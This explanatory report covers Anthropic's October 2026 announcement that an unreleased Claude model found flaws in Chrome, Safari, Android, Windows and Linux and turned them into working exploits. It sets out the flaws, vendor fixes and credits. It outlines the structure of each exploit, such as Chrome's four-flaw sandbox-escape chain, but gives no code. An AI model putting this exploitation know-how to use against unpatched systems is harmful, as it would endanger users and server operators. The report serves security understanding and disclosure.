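# Anthropic's unreleased research model and its exploits for Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux (October 2026)

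## What Anthropic announced, and the terms needed to follow it

On 27 October 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that one of its unreleased models had found security flaws in two web browsers, Google's Chrome and Apple's Safari, and in three operating systems, Android, Windows and Linux. In laboratory tests, the model had also turned those flaws into working attacks. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team described the work in *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026). The team stress-tests Anthropic's systems to learn what they can already do, and its page, *Frontier Red Team*, lists its fields as cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems.

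The model belongs to the Claude family but has no public name. Anthropic calls it only an "unreleased, internal research model" and says the work took place over "the past few months". A month later, Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a model in nearly the same words. That paper is about a flaw in the low-level software that starts up most servers. It is unclear from the wording whether the same model did both jobs.

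Nobody has seen the attacks outside the laboratory. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026), the model built them after Anthropic's researchers prompted it, and Anthropic reported every flaw to the software's maker before publishing. Microsoft patched the Windows flaw in April 2026, and Apple released its fix on 29 June. The Linux patch followed on 15 October and Google's Chrome 156 on 20 October, a week before the announcement. The Hacker News found no public record of an Android fix and relied on Anthropic's statement that Google had made one.

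Apple and Google credit Anthropic and Claude for particular fixes, so anyone can confirm those contributions with the vendors. But the public has only Anthropic's word for how much the model did without help. In *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux*, a report for the Czech technology site Root.cz, Krčmář noted that no one had independently repeated the tests.

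### Five results of different kinds

Two of the attacks achieved remote code execution, which means running one's own program on someone else's machine from a distance. In Chrome, a single visit to a web page was enough to start a program on the computer outside the browser's sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach if someone takes it over. On Linux, the attack ran commands over the network as root, the account with full control of the system, with no login and no action by any user.

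Two more exploits expose private data. In Safari, a malicious website could read information from other sites where the user was signed in, such as an email or bank account. Someone holding a locked Android phone could copy photos and other data from it over a USB cable. *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (Ticong, 2026) identifies the test phone as a Google Pixel 9.

The Windows attack crashes a server over the network, and an attacker can keep the server down by repeating it. This is denial of service, an attack that makes a machine unavailable without reading or changing its data. The Windows attack also doesn't let the attacker run code on the server.

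Anthropic calls all five "attack chains", which is a loose use of the term. Strictly, an exploit chain uses several flaws in turn, each to get past a different barrier. The Chrome attack fits that description, but Punto Informatico's *Claude ha hackerato Chrome, Safari e Android in pochi secondi* reports that the Windows attack needed only one flaw and that the Linux attack used the same flaw twice. "Exploit" is therefore the safer word for the five as a group.

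### Vulnerabilities, exploits and proofs of concept

The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, has more than a dozen definitions. The plainest is an error, flaw or mistake in software that permits or causes unintended behaviour, which would literally include a misplaced button. The CVE Program's *Terminology* is narrower and requires harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means that someone can read what they should not, change what they should not, or keep rightful users out. The Safari and Android exploits compromised confidentiality and the Windows exploit compromised availability, while an attacker with root on a Linux server can compromise all three.

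Two of the results are close to the limits of this definition. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), a physical attack on a device does not normally reveal a vulnerability, unless the product has a feature meant to resist that attack. A phone's lock screen is such a feature. The rules also exclude brute-force denial of service, where an attacker sends more traffic than a machine can handle. The Windows flaw has its own entry in the CVE catalogue, which classes it as a software mistake rather than a brute-force attack.

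An exploit is a program or an input that takes advantage of a vulnerability. News reports often confuse the two, using "found a flaw" and "hacked the browser" for the same event. A vulnerability can sit unnoticed in a program for decades. Somebody has to build an exploit, and many vulnerabilities never lead to one because the mistake gives an attacker too little control or some other protection blocks the attack.

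A proof of concept is a harmless demonstration that an exploit works. In the Chrome test, the exploit opened the Calculator app on an ordinary Mac within seconds of the web page loading. Opening Calculator does no damage, but the same exploit could start another program. Punto Informatico points out that a working exploit is more useful to the software's maker than a vague report, because it shows how much harm the flaw can do and helps engineers decide what to repair first.

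### CVE numbers and severity ratings

CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Each entry has a unique identifier, such as CVE-2026-33096 for the Windows flaw, so that software makers, researchers and IT departments can be sure they mean the same flaw. The CVE Program authorises many organisations to assign these identifiers, and the one whose remit fits best, often the product's maker, gets the first chance. Flaws that engineers can fix independently of each other should get separate identifiers. Anthropic's total of 62 CVEs for Chrome therefore represents close to 62 separate fixes, not 62 attacks.

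Severity ratings are less uniform. The most common system is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* lists scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 or above as critical in the versions now in use. NIST warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". A critical flaw in a feature that almost nobody turns on may endanger few people. A high score can also reflect missing information. When a maker announces a flaw but withholds all detail, NIST's analysts assume the worst and score it 10.0.

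Google rates Chrome's flaws on its own non-numerical scale. The *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues* for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, reserve "critical" for flaws that let an attacker read or write anything on the computer that the user could. "High" covers, among other things, running code inside the sandbox and reading one website's data from another. The Safari result would be rated "high" in Chrome. The guidelines also rate the individual flaws in a chain lower than the chain as a whole, so the individual ratings can understate what the flaws do together.

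### Zero-days and N-days

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, but the term is also used in other ways. *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of security flaws, sets out competing meanings. Some people use the word for a flaw that becomes public before the maker hears of it, others for any flaw that becomes public before a fix exists. Suppose a researcher reports a flaw to Google privately and the details leak a week later, before Google has fixed it. The flaw is a zero-day in the second sense but not in the first, because Google already knew about it.

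An N-day is a flaw that has become public knowledge, where N is the number of days since it did. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an earlier report by the same Anthropic team, defines N-days as vulnerabilities that are "known but not yet widely patched". By 27 October the flaws behind the five exploits were N-days at most, and only phones, browsers and servers without current updates were still vulnerable.

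The move from one state to the other is usually deliberate. Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and withholds the details for an agreed time, so that the maker can fix it before the details are published.

Zero-days are also useful for testing AI models. A model that reproduces a known exploit may only be repeating something from its training data. Carlini and colleagues argue that this cannot explain how a model finds a flaw that nobody knew about, and partly for that reason their team moved its testing towards real, unexamined software.

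### Three mistakes that recur

Browsers and operating systems are written largely in C and C++, older programming languages that leave much of the work of managing memory to the programmer. A running program constantly reserves pieces of the computer's memory, stores data in them and releases them. Mistakes in this process can have serious effects, because the same memory holds both private data and the information that determines what the program does next.

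- A *use-after-free* happens when a program goes on using a piece of memory after giving it back. It resembles a hotel key card that still works after checkout: by the time the former guest opens the door, the room holds somebody else's luggage.
- A *race condition* is a mistake of timing. Two people with a joint account of £100 check the balance at different cash machines in the same second, and each of them withdraws the full amount. Every step was correct on its own, but the bank left a gap between the check and the payment.
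- An *out-of-bounds read* happens when a program reads past the end of the data it should be looking at. A clerk who has permission to read out one letter, and who does not notice where it ends, carries on into the next person's letter in the pile.

A race condition need not involve memory, as in the bank example, but in a browser or an operating system it often leads to memory errors of the other kinds. Flaws in the same class can differ widely in severity. Under Chromium's guidelines, an out-of-bounds read of one byte is low severity if the attacker cannot control which byte is read. It is high severity if an attacker who already controls a web page's process can choose 16 or more bytes to read from the main browser process.

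### Why one flaw is rarely enough

Engineers who build browsers and operating systems assume that some mistakes will survive every review, so they design their software to limit the damage a single mistake can do. This approach is called defence in depth. In Chrome, for example, code from a web page runs in a component called V8, which has its own sandbox. In a description of its exploit tests, Anthropic explains that this sandbox isolates the memory that holds the page's objects, so that a flaw in V8 does not let an attacker get deeper into the browser. An attacker who escapes this sandbox controls roughly one browser tab. The process that runs the tab is inside a second sandbox, which keeps it away from the user's files and from other programs. Only the main browser process, which runs outside the second sandbox, has wider powers.

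Other defences target a whole class of mistake. Chrome's MiraclePtr aims to make use-after-free flaws impossible to exploit, and Chromium treats any flaw that MiraclePtr fully covers as an ordinary bug with no security rating.

An earlier experiment with Claude gives some idea of how much protection the layers add. Claude wrote exploits for Mozilla's Firefox browser, but they worked only in a test environment from which Anthropic had removed several protections, including the sandbox. Anthropic called the exploits "crude" and acknowledged that Firefox's other layers would have been effective against them. It also noted that flaws that let an attacker escape a sandbox do exist, and that an exploit like Claude's is one necessary part of a complete attack.

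An attacker needs a flaw for each layer to get through them all, and some of the flaws in a chain may look trivial. Chromium's medium category includes flaws that are harmless alone but dangerous in combination, such as an information leak that makes a later step possible. Someone who judges flaws one at a time could reasonably put off fixing such a leak.

Building a chain is hard for several reasons. The flaws usually lie in different components, so the attacker must know each component well, and each step must leave the attacker exactly where the next one starts. Longer chains are also less reliable. If each of four steps succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The software's maker can also break the chain by fixing any one of the flaws, perhaps without knowing that the chain exists. Crashing a server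 is easier because the attacker does not need to gain control of anything, which helps explain why a single flaw was enough on Windows.

Chaining has therefore been work for highly specialised and expensive research teams. Anthropic says that only a few such teams could do it until now, which is its main reason for presenting the October results as important. The Hacker News calls this the strongest claim in the announcement and adds that it rests on Anthropic's own account. "Until now" slightly overstates what is new about the model, because six months earlier Carlini and colleagues had reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic did name, had written a browser exploit that joined four vulnerabilities.

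## Chrome: four flaws that led from a web page to the computer

Anthropic's model used four flaws in turn in its Chrome exploit, according to The Hacker News. TECH+'s *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the same number. Together, the flaws let the exploit get past a series of barriers that should prevent a web page from doing almost anything to the computer that displays it.

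### From the page to the browser process

Most web pages contain small programs, written in JavaScript, that make menus open and maps scroll. V8, the part of Chrome that runs them, is also the first barrier, because JavaScript gives a page no way to choose where in the computer's memory it reads or writes. When a page needs to store a list or a piece of text, V8 picks the place. The chain began with memory corruption in V8. Memory corruption is the general name for a mistake that lets a program change memory it shouldn't.

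The exploit used the second flaw to escape V8's own sandbox, then took control of the process that draws the page. The Hacker News does not name the class of this flaw.

A process is a running program with its own memory, which other programs normally cannot touch. The process that draws the page is still inside Chrome's outer sandbox. When a page needs something outside the sandbox, such as saving a download, this process must send a request to the more privileged browser process, which can reject it. At this point in the chain, an attacker could therefore misuse the page in one tab but could not reach the photos on the user's disk.

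The exploit needed both of the remaining flaws to get past the outer sandbox. One was a race condition in CacheStorage, a feature that lets websites keep copies of files so that their pages can load offline. This flaw did not get the attacker through any barrier by itself, but it let the exploit read memory that should have been out of reach and so learn how the browser process had laid out its memory. Operating systems vary that layout so that an attacker who finds a way to corrupt a program's memory does not know where anything is.

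The last flaw was a use-after-free in FedCM, a feature that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another. The exploit used it to run code outside the sandbox. Either Chrome's MiraclePtr defence did not cover this flaw or the exploit bypassed that defence.

All four flaws were in Chrome, not in the Mac's operating system, so the exploit gave an attacker roughly the same access as the person using the browser. That is enough to read the person's documents, but taking over the operating system would normally require at least one more flaw.

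### The Calculator demonstration

The exploit opened Calculator on a stock Mac with none of its protections removed. Anthropic titled this part of its post "One-click remote code execution in Chrome". The one click is whatever opens the page, such as clicking a link in an email, and the user doesn't have to click anything after the page loads.

The result matters largely because the set-up was ordinary. The Chrome exploit is a "full-chain" exploit, which combines several flaws to escape the sandbox. In March 2026, Anthropic said that Claude was not yet producing such exploits, which "are what would cause real harm". It was writing about one of Claude's Firefox exploits, which worked only with the sandbox removed.

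Researchers customarily open Calculator to show that an exploit works. A web page has no permission to start a program on the computer, so if Calculator appears, code outside the sandbox must have started it. Calculator comes with every Mac and Windows PC and opens in a visible window, so researchers can prove the point without reading a private file or installing anything. besthub.dev's *How Anthropic's Opus Model Generates Real‑World Chrome Exploits* calls a "popped calculator" a "classic indicator" that an attacker has control. Dolan-Gavitt's *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (2026), whose title refers to the custom, describes a different Chrome chain, by the security company XBOW, that also ended by opening Calculator.

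One successful run does not show how often the exploit would succeed across many computers, or that it would work on Windows. Chrome shares much of its code between operating systems, so the Windows version may well have had the same flaws, but an exploit built for one system usually needs changes before it runs on another.

### Four flaws in the chain and 62 in the reports

Anthropic also says it reported 62 flaws to Google that had CVE numbers and fixes as of Chrome 156. All are rated high or critical, and 13 are sandbox escapes. The exploit chained four flaws, but some accounts of the announcement mistakenly say it chained 62.

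An attacker would have no reason to chain 62 flaws, because Chrome has only a few barriers and getting past them takes far fewer. Such a chain would also almost never work. Even if each step independently succeeded 90% of the time, the whole chain would succeed about once in 700 attempts (0.9⁶² ≈ 0.0015).

The 62 are serious flaws that Anthropic found and Google then fixed, whether or not anyone built an exploit for them. They presumably include the four flaws in the chain, because Anthropic reported every flaw it used and Chrome 156 included the fix. The other 58 would then play no part in the published exploit.

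The 13 sandbox escapes deserve more attention than the total. A sandbox escape can let an attacker who controls one tab take control of the computer. An attacker with several escapes might be able to replace one after Google fixed it, but the replacement would have to fit the earlier steps of the attack, which can take a lot of work. The Hacker News does not specify whether all 13 concern Chrome's outer sandbox or some concern the one inside V8.

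The figure also leaves out any reports that Google rejected, had already received from someone else or had not yet dealt with, so it cannot show how often the model raised a false alarm.

### Google's credits in the Chrome 156 notes

Google publishes a list of security fixes with each Chrome release and usually names whoever reported each flaw. These lists are the best public check on Anthropic's figure. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (20 October 2026) reports 353 security fixes in Chrome 156, six of them for critical flaws.

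Most of the 353 were memory bugs. *Memory Bugs Account for Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes* (Arghire, 2026) counted 163 cases of memory corruption and 125 of use-after-free, together about four in five. The total is high, but Chrome 149 had more, with 429 fixes in June 2026. SecurityWeek's *Chrome 149 Patches 429 Vulnerabilities* attributed the surge in Chrome flaws to the likely use of AI.

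Google credits four of the six critical fixes in Chrome 156 to the researcher Xinyang Ge. One credit, for a use-after-free in Chrome's accessibility features, adds "(Anthropic), assisted by Claude", while the other three give only Ge's name. Those three are almost certainly Anthropic's work too, because all four reports are dated between 5 and 8 October and Anthropic lists Ge as a contributor to its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. It is less certain that Claude helped with them, since their credits don't mention it. The remaining two critical fixes came from Google itself and from OpenAI's Codex Security.

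Ge's name is much rarer among the less severe flaws. The list puts critical fixes first, and its first 45 entries consist of those six and 39 with a high rating. These credits break down as follows:

| Credited to | Critical | High |
|---|---|---|
| Xinyang Ge, with Anthropic and Claude named | 1 | 1 |
| Xinyang Ge, name only | 3 | 1 |
| Google | 1 | 20 |
| OpenAI Codex Security | 1 | 1 |
| Other outside researchers | 0 | 16 |

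In this part of the list, Ge reported two-thirds of the critical flaws but about one in twenty of the high-severity ones. Google's staff and tools account for nearly half of the 45 entries.

The six credits fall far short of 62, and The Hacker News also noted that Google credits Ge, Anthropic and Claude for specific fixes but not for all 62. This gap does not show that Anthropic's figure is wrong, because "as of Chrome 156" includes earlier releases, in which Google had already fixed some of the flaws Anthropic found. Two weeks earlier, Chrome 155 fixed critical memory flaws that Anthropic, with Claude, and OpenAI's Codex had found, as Cubbins reported in *Google ships fresh Chrome update to fix 247 security flaws* (2026). Even a complete count for Chrome 156 alone could therefore be lower than 62. Counting is also harder when credits give only a person's name, because they do not show whether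 an AI model helped to find the flaw.

The credits confirm that Google accepted flaws reported by Anthropic as real, gave several of them its highest rating and, in some cases, acknowledged Claude's part in finding them. The public still depends on Anthropic for the full total.

Google's list does not show which four flaws made up the chain either. Google may restrict access to the details of a flaw until most users have the fix, and a matching component name is not enough to identify a flaw. For example, the Chrome 156 list includes a flaw in CacheStorage, one of the components in the chain, but Google describes it as memory corruption rather than a race condition. Google credits it to Salvatore Gulizia, who reported it in August and has no stated connection with Anthropic.

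### Further fixes on the day of the announcement

Anthropic also reported flaws to Google beyond those that Chrome 156 fixed. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) of 27 October, the day of Anthropic's announcement, lists 52 more security fixes. Four are for critical flaws. Google credits all four to Ge and also names Anthropic and Claude in the credits for two of them.

Ge is credited on at least 15 of the 52 fixes, and six of those credits mention Anthropic and Claude. Two more fixes credit Anthropic together with Ada Logics, a security firm. So Anthropic had a part in about a third of the fixes, a much larger share than in the first 45 entries of the previous list. Ge's latest reports date from 17 October, three days before Google released Chrome 156.

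If "as of Chrome 156" refers to the release that The Hacker News dates to 20 October, these 17 fixes are in addition to the 62, and Anthropic's total for Chrome was at least 79 by the day it announced 62. Some of them may not be the work of the unreleased model, because Google credits only "Claude", a name that several Anthropic models share.

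## Safari and Android: private data exposed

The Chrome exploit could start programs on someone's computer, while the exploits for Safari and Android only copied private data.

### The rule that keeps websites apart

Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which forbids a page from one website from reading another website's data. An origin is roughly a site's address, so a recipe site and a bank have different origins.

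The rule matters because people stay signed in. When a customer signs in to a bank, the bank's site gives the browser a small piece of data called a cookie. The browser sends the cookie back each time the customer opens another of the bank's pages, so the customer doesn't have to type the password again. A browser may hold cookies and open pages from dozens of sites at once, and the same-origin policy keeps the recipe site from looking at any of the others.

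A single page can also mix content from several origins. University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* gives the example of a malicious advertisement that steals content from the sensitive page around it. The policy normally prevents this. The researchers were testing browsers with built-in AI assistants, which an attacker may be able to trick into passing the data along even though the policy itself still works. The Safari exploit bypassed the policy in the browser, so it didn't need an assistant.

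### What one visit could reveal

According to The Hacker News, the exploit needed only one visit to a malicious page. Anthropic calls it a "one-click exploit chain". As with Chrome, the "click" is whatever action opens the page.

If someone who is signed in to an email account follows a link to such a page, the page could read data from the email site with the account owner's access. A strong password or a security code sent by text message would not help, because both protect only the sign-in, which the user has already completed.

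Exposed email is probably more serious than an exposed bank account. Banks usually sign customers out after a few minutes of inactivity, while many people stay signed in to email for months. Inboxes also tend to contain links for resetting passwords on other sites. Someone who can read a bank's pages can see the customer's balance and recent payments, but banks often require further confirmation before sending money.

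A similar flaw, found by other people and also fixed in Apple's update of 29 June, gives an idea of how serious this is. It let a malicious website take data from other sites. Intruder, a security company that tracks CVE entries, lists its CVSS score as 8.1, which is high but not critical. The score reflects an attack that works over the internet and needs no account, but requires the victim to do something, such as open a page.

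### Apple's fix and its credits

Apple released the Safari fix for iPhones and iPads in iOS and iPadOS 26.5.2. Expert Insights' *Apple Ships WebKit Fixes Early* (2026) reports that updates for Macs and Safari came out the same day. Most of the flaws were in WebKit, the engine Safari uses to display web pages. Every browser on the iPhone also uses WebKit, so iPhone owners who used Chrome would probably have been no safer from a WebKit flaw.

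Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.5.2 and iPadOS 26.5.2* (2026) lists 37 CVE numbers. Press counts are lower, as in MacRumors' *iOS 26.5.2 Patches More Than 25 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), probably because Apple groups several flaws under one description.

Apple credits one of the 37, CVE-2026-43715, to "Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini with Claude, Anthropic". It is a use-after-free flaw in WebKit that could lead to memory corruption. Both men are research scientists at Anthropic, and Carlini also co-wrote the company's April report on Claude Mythos Preview. The same list credits OpenAI's Codex Security three times, and one entry mentions GLM, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

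Apple's notes do not establish that CVE-2026-43715 is the flaw behind the Safari exploit. Three entries describe cross-origin problems, which is the effect Anthropic reported, but Apple credits all three to people with no stated connection to Anthropic. The entry that names Anthropic mentions only memory corruption.

The two can be reconciled in several ways. A memory flaw can have the same effect as a faulty check if it lets a page interfere with the code that does the checking, so CVE-2026-43715 may well have been part of the exploit. If Anthropic means "chain" in the strict sense, there was at least one more flaw, which could be one that somebody else reported first or one of the two in the list for which Apple names no finder.

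Nasr and Carlini continued working on WebKit after June. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.6 and iPadOS 26.6* (2026), released with the next update on 27 July, credits them with two more flaws, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. One is a memory flaw that could crash Safari, and the other is in the part of WebKit that handles storage. Neither is known to be linked to the exploit.

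### Whether Apple fixed the flaw in a day

Apple's notes show that the company did not release the update to everyone on the day it learned of the Safari flaw. Some accounts say Apple fixed the flaw that same day, but this can't be confirmed from the notes, which don't give the dates of any reports.

According to the notes, the fixes in 26.5.2 first appeared in the betas of iOS 26.6, Apple's trial versions for testers, so Apple must have had them before 29 June. The notes also give each WebKit flaw's number in the project's bug tracker, where reports are numbered in the order they arrive. The number for the flaw credited to Anthropic is more than 3,700 lower than the highest in the same update. Even a busy project does not receive that many reports in a day, so at least this flaw was reported some time before the release.

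A weaker version of the claim could still be true. An Apple engineer may have fixed the code within hours, and testers may have received the fix soon after. But most iPhone owners had no protection until the public update.

Apple did release these fixes early instead of leaving them for iOS 26.6, four weeks later. Notebookcheck reports that it did so because AI tools make it faster to turn a patch into a working attack. Attackers can examine a beta too, and a fix in it may reveal a flaw that phones without the beta still have. According to MacRumors, Apple knew of no attacks that used any of the flaws fixed in the update.

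### What a lock screen protects

The lock screen is meant to keep a phone's contents from anyone who does not have the owner's PIN, fingerprint or face. Android also encrypts files, and the keys to most of them become available only when the owner first enters the PIN after a restart. Those keys then stay available even while the screen is locked, so that apps can keep working in the background. A stolen phone has usually been unlocked since its last restart, so its files depend heavily on the lock screen for protection.

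The protection extends to the USB port. When someone plugs a locked Android phone into a computer, the phone normally charges but does not show its files until the owner unlocks it.

The model's exploit got past this protection on the test phone, a Pixel 9. InternetUA's *Зламав Chrome, Windows і Android за секунди* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, mentions only photos and other files, not sending messages as the owner or using a banking app. The reported result is therefore more limited than a full unlock with the PIN, which Anthropic's title for it, "Android lock screen bypass", could suggest.

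Apple and Google publish the source code for only some of the software on their devices. Punto Informatico reports that, for software without available source code, the model had reverse-engineering tools, which help work out how a finished program behaves.

One of the flaws Apple fixed in iOS 26.6 could have let someone with physical access see sensitive data during iPhone Mirroring, a feature that displays the phone's screen on a Mac.

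### A fix without a public record

The Android result is the least documented of the five because Anthropic's statement is the only evidence of a fix. No date or version number is public for it, as there is for Safari, where only the exact flaws are uncertain. Pixel 9 owners therefore cannot look up which update contains the fix and can only install the latest one.

A record would normally appear either in Google's regular security bulletins for Android as a whole or in a bulletin published by a phone or chip maker. According to the November edition of the Android (2025) security bulletin, a phone must have the fixes in the main bulletin before its maker can declare the latest security patch level, the date in the phone's settings that shows how current its protection is. Fixes in a maker's own bulletin, such as the one for Pixel phones, do not count towards that level.

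A test on one Pixel 9 cannot show whether the flaw was in code that all Android phones share or in something specific to the Pixel. If the code was shared, Samsung and Motorola phones may have had the flaw too, and their owners would need a fix from their own manufacturer; otherwise, they were never at risk from it.

The record could be missing for innocent reasons. Google may have listed the flaw under a description that nobody outside the company can match to Anthropic's account, or it may list the flaw later. Google has made late changes before. In April 2026 it revised the list of issues in its November 2025 Android bulletin, more than five months after first publishing it.

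Anyone searching for this flaw may also find an Android 16 bug that involves the lock screen but is otherwise unrelated. In July 2026, PhoneArena reported that the bug let anyone holding a locked phone send text and WhatsApp messages in the owner's name through Gemini, Google's AI assistant, if the owner had made Gemini available from the lock screen. A researcher had reproduced it in May on a fully updated Pixel 6a, according to the security company Bitdefender, and Google was still working on a fix in July. Anthropic's exploit copied the owner's files instead of sending messages.

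### Who could have used each exploit

Before the fixes, the Safari exploit would have suited an attacker who wanted to reach many people. Anyone with the exploit and a website could have used it from another country, and attacking a thousand visitors would have taken little more effort than attacking one. The attacker would not have needed to know who the visitors were. What each visitor lost would have depended on which sites they were signed in to, and a visitor signed in to none would have lost little. Most victims would probably not have noticed, since visiting a web page is ordinary.

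The Android exploit would have worked only for someone who had the phone in hand. That rules out nearly everyone on the internet but leaves some people with a strong interest in a particular phone, such as a thief, an abusive partner, or a police officer or border guard who has taken it from its owner. For a journalist with confidential sources, such an attacker may be more worrying than a malicious website. The photos and files on a phone can also go back years and include things the owner never put online.

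The Safari flaw could clearly affect more people than the Android flaw, so most people had more to fear from it. Roughly speaking, the Android flaw threatened only one person at a time, but an attacker could choose that person.

The fixes also protect people unequally. Once an iPhone has the June update, a malicious page can no longer use the flaws Apple fixed. A locked Android phone stolen or confiscated before the fix may never receive it, because whoever has the phone can keep it offline. Its files could remain exposed to anyone who later obtains a working exploit.

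## Windows and Linux: servers attacked over the network

The remaining two exploits attack servers, the computers that run websites, email and other online services. Someone attacking a phone or laptop often needs its owner to do something, such as open a page, but a server accepts requests from strangers, so an attacker can send it a harmful one without tricking anybody. This is why Anthropic calls the Linux result "zero-click". But the Windows exploit works only on servers that use HTTP/3, and the Linux exploit works only on servers that use multipath TCP.

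### How HTTP/3 requests could crash Windows

HTTP is the set of rules that browsers and web servers follow to request and send pages. Older versions deliver data strictly in order, so one lost piece holds up everything behind it. With HTTP/3, the newest version, a lost piece of one photo delays only that photo, which helps most on poor mobile connections. Sites that offer HTTP/3 normally support the older versions too, and the browser picks one automatically.

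The Windows flaw, CVE-2026-33096, is an out-of-bounds read in HTTP.sys, the part of Windows that receives web requests. Cybersecurity Help's *Remote denial of service in Microsoft IIS HTTP.sys driver* (2026), a bulletin published the day of the fix, attributes the flaw to how HTTP.sys handles HTTP/3 requests.

HTTP.sys runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, devices and the network. Windows can close an ordinary program that fails and carry on, but if the kernel tries to read memory it can't use, Windows normally stops the whole machine to avoid damaging data. A crash in HTTP.sys therefore takes down everything on the server, including services unrelated to the web. Windows servers usually restart by themselves, but an attacker could crash the machine again.

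Some out-of-bounds reads are worse than this because they reveal what is in the memory. Heartbleed, a flaw that researchers found in the encryption software OpenSSL in 2014, let attackers collect passwords from servers this way. The Windows flaw doesn't reveal the memory's contents. STAR Labs' *Windows HTTP.sys* (2026) lists its official severity ratings as high impact on availability and none on confidentiality or integrity. InternetUA also reports that the exploit gave no access to stored data.

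### Which Windows machines were exposed

STAR Labs counts 13 affected Microsoft products, not all of them for servers. *CVE-2026-33096* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists several releases of Windows 11, which runs mainly on desktops and laptops.

An attacker could have crashed far fewer machines than this list suggests, because few laptops answer web requests from the internet. Many servers were also safe. In Windows Server 2022, for example, HTTP/3 is off until an administrator turns it on. Some websites also put another company's network between their servers and the public. That network may accept HTTP/3 from visitors but pass their requests on in an older version of HTTP, in which case the attack would not reach the Windows server.

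In the month of Anthropic's announcement, the security company FoxIO disclosed denial-of-service flaws in seven pieces of software, besides Windows, that handle HTTP/3. Three of them had no patch yet, according to The Hacker News' *New QPACK Flaws Can Crash HTTP/3 Servers* (2026). The flaws are in how the software unpacks a request's headers, the lines that describe what the browser wants, and an attacker can use them to exhaust a server's memory.

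### A Windows fix six months before the announcement

Microsoft published the flaw and its fix on 14 April 2026, more than six months before Anthropic announced the exploit. The official CVE record, MITRE's *HTTP.sys Denial of Service Vulnerability* (2026), also shows that the flaw's CVE number dates from 17 March. Microsoft probably knew about the flaw by then, although an organisation can reserve a number before it has a flaw to assign it to.

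Anthropic says the same unreleased research model produced the Windows exploit and the other four, and dates the work only to "the past few months". The Hacker News found that the record for CVE-2026-33096 credits no one with finding the flaw. Public records show that the flaw was real and that Microsoft fixed it, but the link to Anthropic and its model rests on the company's account, which those records neither confirm nor contradict.

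Microsoft rated exploitation of the flaw "less likely" and exploit code "unproven", according to STAR Labs. Anthropic's exploit shows that a working attack was possible, at least in a laboratory, but such assessments are mainly about what criminals will do. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System also estimates the chance that somebody will use a flaw in a real attack within 30 days. In June its estimate for CVE-2026-33096 was about 1%, which was still higher than for more than half of the flaws it scores, because attackers never use most of them.

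### Multipath TCP and the Linux takeover

Most internet connections use TCP, a set of rules for delivering data complete and in the right order. An ordinary TCP connection follows one path. If someone on a video call leaves home and loses the Wi-Fi, the phone has to open a new connection over the mobile network. Multipath TCP lets a single connection use several paths at once, so the call could continue over the mobile network when the Wi-Fi fades. According to Halo Security, a company that checks its customers' systems for weaknesses, typical uses include phones that switch networks in this way and specialised traffic inside data centres.

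The Linux flaw, CVE-2026-98432, is in the kernel code that sets up new TCP connections over IPv4, the older but still widely used internet addressing system. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) describes it as a race condition that can lead to a use-after-free.

Anthropic's exploit used this flaw to run commands as root. An attacker with root access can read, change or delete any file on the server, create accounts and switch off the security software. That access also exposes any credentials the server uses, such as the password to a customer database on another machine.

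Claude Mythos Preview had already built a similar exploit that gained root over the network on FreeBSD, a different operating system, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*.

More is publicly documented about the Linux flaw than the Windows one. The Linux fix lists Xinyang Ge, the Anthropic researcher also named on many of the Chrome fixes, as the person who reported the flaw. But neither the fix nor the CVE record mentions multipath TCP, and The Hacker News notes that Anthropic is the only source for that part of the account.

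### How many Linux servers met the condition

The Linux exploit works only on servers that run a multipath TCP listener, a condition missing from headlines about the model breaking into "Linux". A listener is a program that waits for other computers to connect to it, such as a web server. On Linux, a program must request multipath TCP when it starts to listen, and most older programs never do.

InternetUA correctly points out that the attack needs a specific network configuration and would not work on every Linux system. The configuration is more common than this description suggests because many developers write server software in Go, a programming language that Google created. Since version 1.24, released in February 2025, Go programs have asked for multipath TCP by default whenever they listen for connections. The Go Security Team warned developers about this on 29 October, two days after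 Anthropic's announcement.

*Linux Kernel CVE-2026-98432* (Alum, 2026) lists the kinds of software this affects, including programs that receive a website's traffic and pass it to other servers, and many tools that companies write for themselves. The kernel's setting for multipath TCP is also on by default, though an administrator can turn it off. An administrator may therefore be running a multipath TCP listener without having chosen to.

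Alum concludes that the condition is the default for "a large slice of modern server software". Alum's employer, Suriq, sells security monitoring and so benefits from customers' concern, but the Go team's warning supports the main point. Neither Alum nor the Go team says how many servers have the condition. Many Go programs also serve only other machines inside a company, behind a firewall, where outsiders can't reach them. The evidence shows that the set-up is ordinary, but not what share of Linux servers on the internet had it.

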